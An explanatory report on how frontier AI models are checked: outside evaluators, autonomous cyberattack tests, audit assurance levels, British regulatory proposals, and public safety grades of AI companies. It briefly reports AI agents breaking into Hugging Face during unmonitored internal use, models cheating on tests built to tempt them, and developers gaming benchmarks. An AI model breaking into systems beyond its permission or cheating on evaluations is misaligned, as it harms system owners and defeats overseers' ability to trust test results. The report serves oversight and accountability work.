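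Developers also bring in private evaluators such as Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. These groups may get an early copy of the model, a version trained not to refuse, or a chance to comment on the developer's evidence. OpenAI, for example, considered its detailed biological threat scenarios too dangerous to publish, so it showed them to selected outsiders.

The developer sets most of the terms of an evaluator's access. Brundage and colleagues write that this access usually depends on individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluation. An evaluator can decline to vouch for a model, as Apollo in effect did after its three days with Astra, but it can't delay the launch.

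Even so, these evaluators sometimes complicate a developer's conclusion. Irregular, a security firm, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. The successful attacks included some on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

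A Critical rating concerns hardened systems, so Irregular's results alone would have supported it less strongly than the trials by OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI still chose the stricter rating and published the result that counted against that rating, as a developer should when the evidence is mixed.

The British institute provided better support in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models got a goal, which was to take control of the company's research systems, and no instructions on how to reach it. They designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports the number of runs:

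| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

(A fault in the infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

This is close to OpenAI's second route to a Critical rating, planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. It is outside evidence for a claim that had rested largely on the company's own experts, though it came three months after the release.

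The test also has a serious flaw. The institute had misconfigured a router, so the models could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The safeguards were also off, no security team was watching, and a Windows feature that protects login details was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it still advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice seems reasonable given the quality of the evidence.

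### Audits and their levels of assurance

Most of these checks examine a model, but Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company that makes it. The auditors would verify the developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need secure access to information such as training methods, decision records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews.

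An audit of this kind might have revealed the gap before the Hugging Face attack if the auditor had asked which internal tests ran without monitoring.

Auditors can reach conclusions with very different degrees of confidence, so the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can conclude | What it can't conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
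| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Whether claims about a particular system seem to hold | Whether the company left out something important, or manages risk well as a whole | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company manages its risks more broadly | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor | A near-term goal |
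| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | That no serious deception took place | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent verification that the auditor need not trust the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | That nothing will go wrong | No |

The levels measure confidence in an audit, not safety. An auditor working at AAL-4 could conclude with great confidence that a company is reckless. A company that advertises "AAL-2" is telling customers how closely it was audited, but they still need to read the auditor's findings.

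Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the most advanced developers should reach AAL-2 soon. They accept that the two highest levels aren't yet possible, technically or organisationally, so even a good auditor can't yet rule out that a determined company is hiding something serious.

Audits also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or its software within days. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold. New releases and serious incidents would require a new review. Illinois will require only a yearly audit from 2028. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra less than two months apart, so a yearly audit will be more useful for checking a company's habits than for checking any particular launch.

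The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's access. OpenAI wants federal law to require a yearly audit of whether a developer follows the safety requirements, including its own framework. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that such an audit wouldn't test whether the company's public report is complete or its redactions are justified. She proposes that the company file a full version confidentially with a regulator, and that someone settle disputes about what it can withhold from the public.

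*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the audited company's board and executives get the full audit report, that regulators get it in some cases, and that the public see a summary or a redacted version. The auditor couldn't block a release, but an unfavorable audit could cost the company money if insurers or government buyers required a favorable one. The paper recommends that governments include audits in their purchasing rules.

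### Who pays the auditors, and who they are

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Finally, they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies.

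Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that test AI systems or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions. They know this work better than almost anyone and would also benefit from a rule that required more of it. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but legislators should hear from people with no financial stake in audits before deciding how many to require.

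There are also too few people qualified to check the claims. Khan notes that certified assessors for OpenAI's plan don't exist yet, and neither do agreed methods for measuring some of the risks, such as loss of control. She suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. A government team seems the better place to start while there are so few companies, provided it can pay enough to hire people away from them.

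The same shortage affects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A promise to use an external auditor could mean a great deal or very little, depending on the auditor's access. The auditor might spend a week reading documents the company has selected, or might have access to the training records and the right to interview anyone. The accord will mainly give journalists another promise to check unless the companies name their auditors, state how much access they have and publish at least a summary of the findings.

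### What British MPs want to change

In November 2026 the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, a report on AI safety. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the report's findings. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that each company uses its own safety thresholds and judges whether its own models meet them.

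The committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. It found that the authorities have no legal power to examine a model and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. It also found that no independent body has to check a developer's safety claims, and that no law requires an externally scrutinised safety assessment before a high-risk system is released. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that can discourage staff from raising concerns, so an evaluator can't count on insiders to point out what the documents omit.

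The MPs want the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It would create a regulator with the power to require independent verification, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company can't control. The rules would apply during development as well as at release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

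If the institute stays separate from the regulator, developers may be more open with its researchers, who can't punish them, and the institute could keep publishing awkward findings without having to decide what to do about them. But the regulator would need enough expertise of its own to understand the evidence, and the two bodies would compete for the same small group of specialists.

Parliament also needs better access to the institute, because MPs can't easily use its evidence to scrutinise companies if they struggle to arrange a meeting with it. In a letter to the institute's director on 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), apparently the same committee under an earlier name, complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

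The power to stop a release is the most contested part of any such plan. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. In the United States, according to Khan, the two leading developers have made different proposals. Anthropic suggested a system like the one used for aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests, while OpenAI's plan would let a developer go ahead with such a release.

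Officials with the power to block a release could delay a useful product for months because of a badly designed test, and the router error in Zero Energy shows how easily even good testers make mistakes. A regulator would therefore need deadlines, published standards and an appeals process, much as De Mooy recommends for the White House. A British ban could also keep a hosted model from British customers, but it would do little about a model whose weights a developer had published abroad.

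## Grades from outside groups and what public grades change

Britain does not yet have the regulator its MPs want, and few outsiders in any country can examine a company's private records. Several groups therefore grade AI companies, mostly from public documents. They reduce hundreds of pages to a letter or a percentage, which a legislator can read quickly but easily misinterpret.

### Three ways to grade a company

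The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement for its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, safety tests run by others and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then took an unweighted average of the six domains.

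Stanford's index is more like a checklist. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, with one point for every yes. Topics with more questions therefore count for more, even though there are no explicit weights. For example, 34 of the questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, so a company that keeps all of this secret can't score above 66.

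SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, based its grades only on the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice that a framework doesn't mention gets 0%, a partial description 25% and an exemplary one 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". SaferAI weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

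| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | SaferAI's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Evidence | Public documents, outside tests, company survey | Reports from companies, or information the team collected | Safety frameworks only |
| Weights | Six equal domains; experts choose weights within them | One point per question | Four equal dimensions; fixed weights within them |
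| Highest | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+) | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest | Mistral, 0.33 (F) | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% |
| Main change from the edition before | Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use | Many new or harder questions | No longer counts system cards or research papers |

The last row makes trends hard to read. Stanford's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team had set stricter standards for several questions and added new questions. Part of the fall also reflects less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

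### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

A reasonable reader could choose not to weight the six domains equally. Someone who worries most about human extinction might give half the total weight to existential safety, while someone who worries about today's users might give half to current harms, the domain that covers safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents.

Suppose one domain counts for half and each of the other five for a tenth. Let O be a company's published overall score and D its score in the favoured domain. The six domain scores add up to 6O, so the new overall score is

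0.1 × (6O − D) + 0.5 × D = 0.6O + 0.4D

If current harms made up half of the overall score, the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) would overtake Meta. Meta has an overall score of 1.32 and a D- in current harms, which is worth 0.7, so its new score would be 0.6 × 1.32 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.07. Z.ai has a lower overall score of 0.88 but a C- in current harms, worth 1.7, so its new score would be 1.21.

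| Company | Published score | Half the weight on current harms | Half the weight on existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.12 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.17 | 1.89 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.61 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

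The new scores are approximate because the institute publishes domain results only as letters. It seems to round down, so a D- could be anything from 0.7 to just under 1.0. Even so, Meta would drop from fourth to sixth with the extra weight on current harms. The letters are too coarse to show whether Z.ai would rank above Alibaba, or DeepSeek above xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay in that order whichever of the six domains counts for half, so the top of this ranking is much more reliable than the middle.

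The top of SaferAI's ranking is more fragile. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point only because it scored higher on governance, 49% to 35%. Without governance, OpenAI would lead 33% to 29%.

Letter grades can also make small changes look large. OpenAI went from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and the cut-off is 2.3. If four experts grade a domain and one of them lowers OpenAI by a full letter, its overall score falls by 1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.04, which is more than the actual drop. The institute's text still calls the 2.28 a C+, while its table gives a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

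### Paperwork, openness or safety

Stanford's index grades companies only on openness. IBM's score of 95 means that a customer can find out a great deal about how IBM built its model, but the model could still be easy to misuse. Scores also partly reflect how much effort a company puts into reporting, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher.

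SaferAI measures what companies have promised in writing. Its researchers say they check whether a framework describes a process, but can't tell whether the process is any good. A company could earn points for a capability threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promises it later breaks. The researchers cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

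This explains why Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, by 21% to 20%, while the AI Lab Watch website gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes Meta's lead to its more explicit written commitments and to Google DeepMind's use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other graders also counted research and model cards. Both results are fair, but they measure different things, which a headline about "AI safety rankings" would not make clear.

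The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring safety, because it includes benchmark results and real incidents. It still depends mostly on what companies choose to publish, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. In early July 2026, its experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+. Within days, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The grade did not reflect this risk, but the experts came closer to identifying it in their written comments. They noted that outside testing of OpenAI's models had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and advised the company to assess internal risks first.

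Some groups now grade how the models themselves behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests designed to tempt it, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text they were processing, so a single letter grade for Google DeepMind would show neither result.

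### Companies under other laws

An index that grades companies on what they choose to publish suits countries where companies regulate themselves. In its summer edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave failing grades to both Chinese companies it covered, but warned that it had graded them on practices that are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, such as publishing their own safety policies. China also had binding rules on AI while the United States and Britain had none for frontier models.

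The institute has since tried to correct for this by giving its experts a summary of Chinese law. Chinese companies must, for example, register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launching some services, and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 5% of turnover. In the winter edition, the experts commended several practices that these rules require, and both companies' scores rose sharply.

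The grades fell again in 2026. DeepSeek's went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then to 0.47 in a single year. The company's conduct is unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much. The panel had six members for the first grade, eight for the second and seven for the third, so a change of graders may explain part of the swing.

The correction is limited because the laws cover different dangers. According to the 2026 index, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. A low grade for risk assessment is therefore partly deserved, though a company may have shown its regulator tests that the public never sees. One expert called Z.ai's and Alibaba's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". That seems harsh for companies with a strict regulator, but fair if the regulator isn't asking about the risk in question.

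SaferAI avoided the problem by grading only companies with a published framework, which leaves out every Chinese developer. Zhipu promised a framework at Seoul but never published one, so it is not ranked, while Cohere kept its promise and came last.

### What the graders want

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to create "reputational pressure", according to its two-page summary. The institute's home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the index alongside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

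These two indicators probably matter little. Their domain has ten indicators, so each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score if all ten counted equally. The institute's aims affect the grades more through its decision to make existential safety a sixth of the total and through its choice of experts. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose panel members who had no conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether any one expert lowered a company's score.

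The other graders have ties too. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third of twelve in its study. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so a sceptic can check G42's. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on Stanford's index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia. (Nvidia's open models did badly on the tracker, which is mildly reassuring.)

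None of this makes the grades wrong, and a group with strong views may look harder for problems. But an organisation that wants development to slow down is unlikely to grade too generously.

### Whether AI companies respond

Supporters hope that companies will behave better if the public can compare them. The scores from the last three editions of the AI Safety Index give little sign of this:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
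|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Companies' responses to the institute's advice are more informative. In July 2025 it asked Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Anthropic promised that autumn to do so, and had published the policy by the following summer. The institute gave the same advice to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but a year later none of them had published a full policy, though Google DeepMind had shared some details in its survey answers. Zhipu still hadn't published its framework. The institute had also asked every company for a plan to control systems smarter than people, and none had produced one that the experts considered credible.

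Public grading seems to have worked on Meta. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged the company to answer the index's survey and test its models more thoroughly. By July 2026, Meta had done both and risen two places. In the same period, xAI stopped answering the survey and dropped three places.

Companies also abandoned good practices while the institute was grading them. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only biological-risk trials with human participants. A year later, it found that no company had run such trials for its flagship model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and Anthropic stayed in first place throughout.

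The improvements are weak evidence that grades work. California's disclosure law and the EU's duties took effect during the same period, and the institute links the new and longer safety frameworks to those deadlines. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists exposed its restrictive contracts. The institute also grades nearly all the leading developers, so there is no similar group of ungraded companies for comparison.

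Stanford's 2024 edition provides better evidence of a direct effect. The team asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what they had already published, and fourteen did. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. They probably wouldn't have done so that spring, in that format, if nobody had asked. But this was a change in disclosure, and it didn't last. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

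### Restaurants and heart surgeons

Researchers have studied public grades for much longer in other fields, and two cases are especially relevant. In 1998 Los Angeles County began turning restaurants' hygiene inspections into letter grades, printed on cards that restaurants displayed in their windows. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, which allowed researchers to compare them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and customers began paying attention to hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had cut admissions by 20%.

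For years this was the standard example of a grade that worked. Then Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and separate data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards appeared, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The fall in illness was therefore not good evidence that the cards worked. Without it, the higher inspection scores are also less convincing, since inspectors may have become more generous.

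Ho is now on the advisory board of Stanford's transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM. His reanalysis is a reason to be cautious about crediting an index when a company's grade rises after the index appears.

Heart surgery shows how a grade can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared these two states with others, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They studied all heart attack patients as well as those who had surgery. Including the wider group mattered because surgeons could improve their published results by turning risky patients away.

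Surgeons in the two states did shift towards healthier patients. Very ill patients became more likely to reach hospitals that were good at treating them, but overall the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, particularly for the sickest. The researchers limited this conclusion to the short run.

The adjustment for illness didn't prevent this because a surgeon can see things that a form does not record. Suppose 100 patients look the same on the form, but 90 have a 2% risk of dying and ten frail ones have a 20% risk. A surgeon who operates on all of them should expect 3.8 deaths. If the surgeon refuses the ten frail patients, the expected death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, even though the surgery is no better.

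AI companies have similar options. A developer can skip a test that its model might fail, make commitments too vague to break, or tune a model to a benchmark that graders use. SaferAI also recognises the opposite danger, that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

### Which conditions AI releases meet

Hygiene cards had several advantages over AI grades. Inspectors went into the kitchens they graded, whereas most AI graders read what developers have written about their own work. Diners saw the card at the door, but someone choosing an AI model has to look for the index, which may be out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026, three months before OpenAI released Astra, and its home page still listed that edition on 2 December.

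For catastrophic risks, customers are likely to put less pressure on AI developers than they did on restaurants, so more depends on governments, investors and staff. A diner who avoids a restaurant graded C also avoids most of the risk. But if criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, having chosen a safer model for itself doesn't protect the hospital. Customers who want a model that is good at hacking may even prefer the developer with weaker safeguards.

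Other conditions are more favourable. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so they are easy to compare, and the press covers the results. Business customers can often switch between models. Most leading companies care enough about their image to answer a long questionnaire. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle of Stanford's index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, public grades may discourage the worst practices without giving the leaders much reason to improve.

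Gray Swan's tracker is the closest thing to a hygiene card, because outsiders test the product and can repeat the tests when a new version appears. A company with its own servers could check the tracker before choosing a model with downloadable weights to install. As with the heart surgery grades, those being graded can game the tracker. Developers can train against published benchmarks, so Gray Swan will need to keep some of its tests secret and replace them often.
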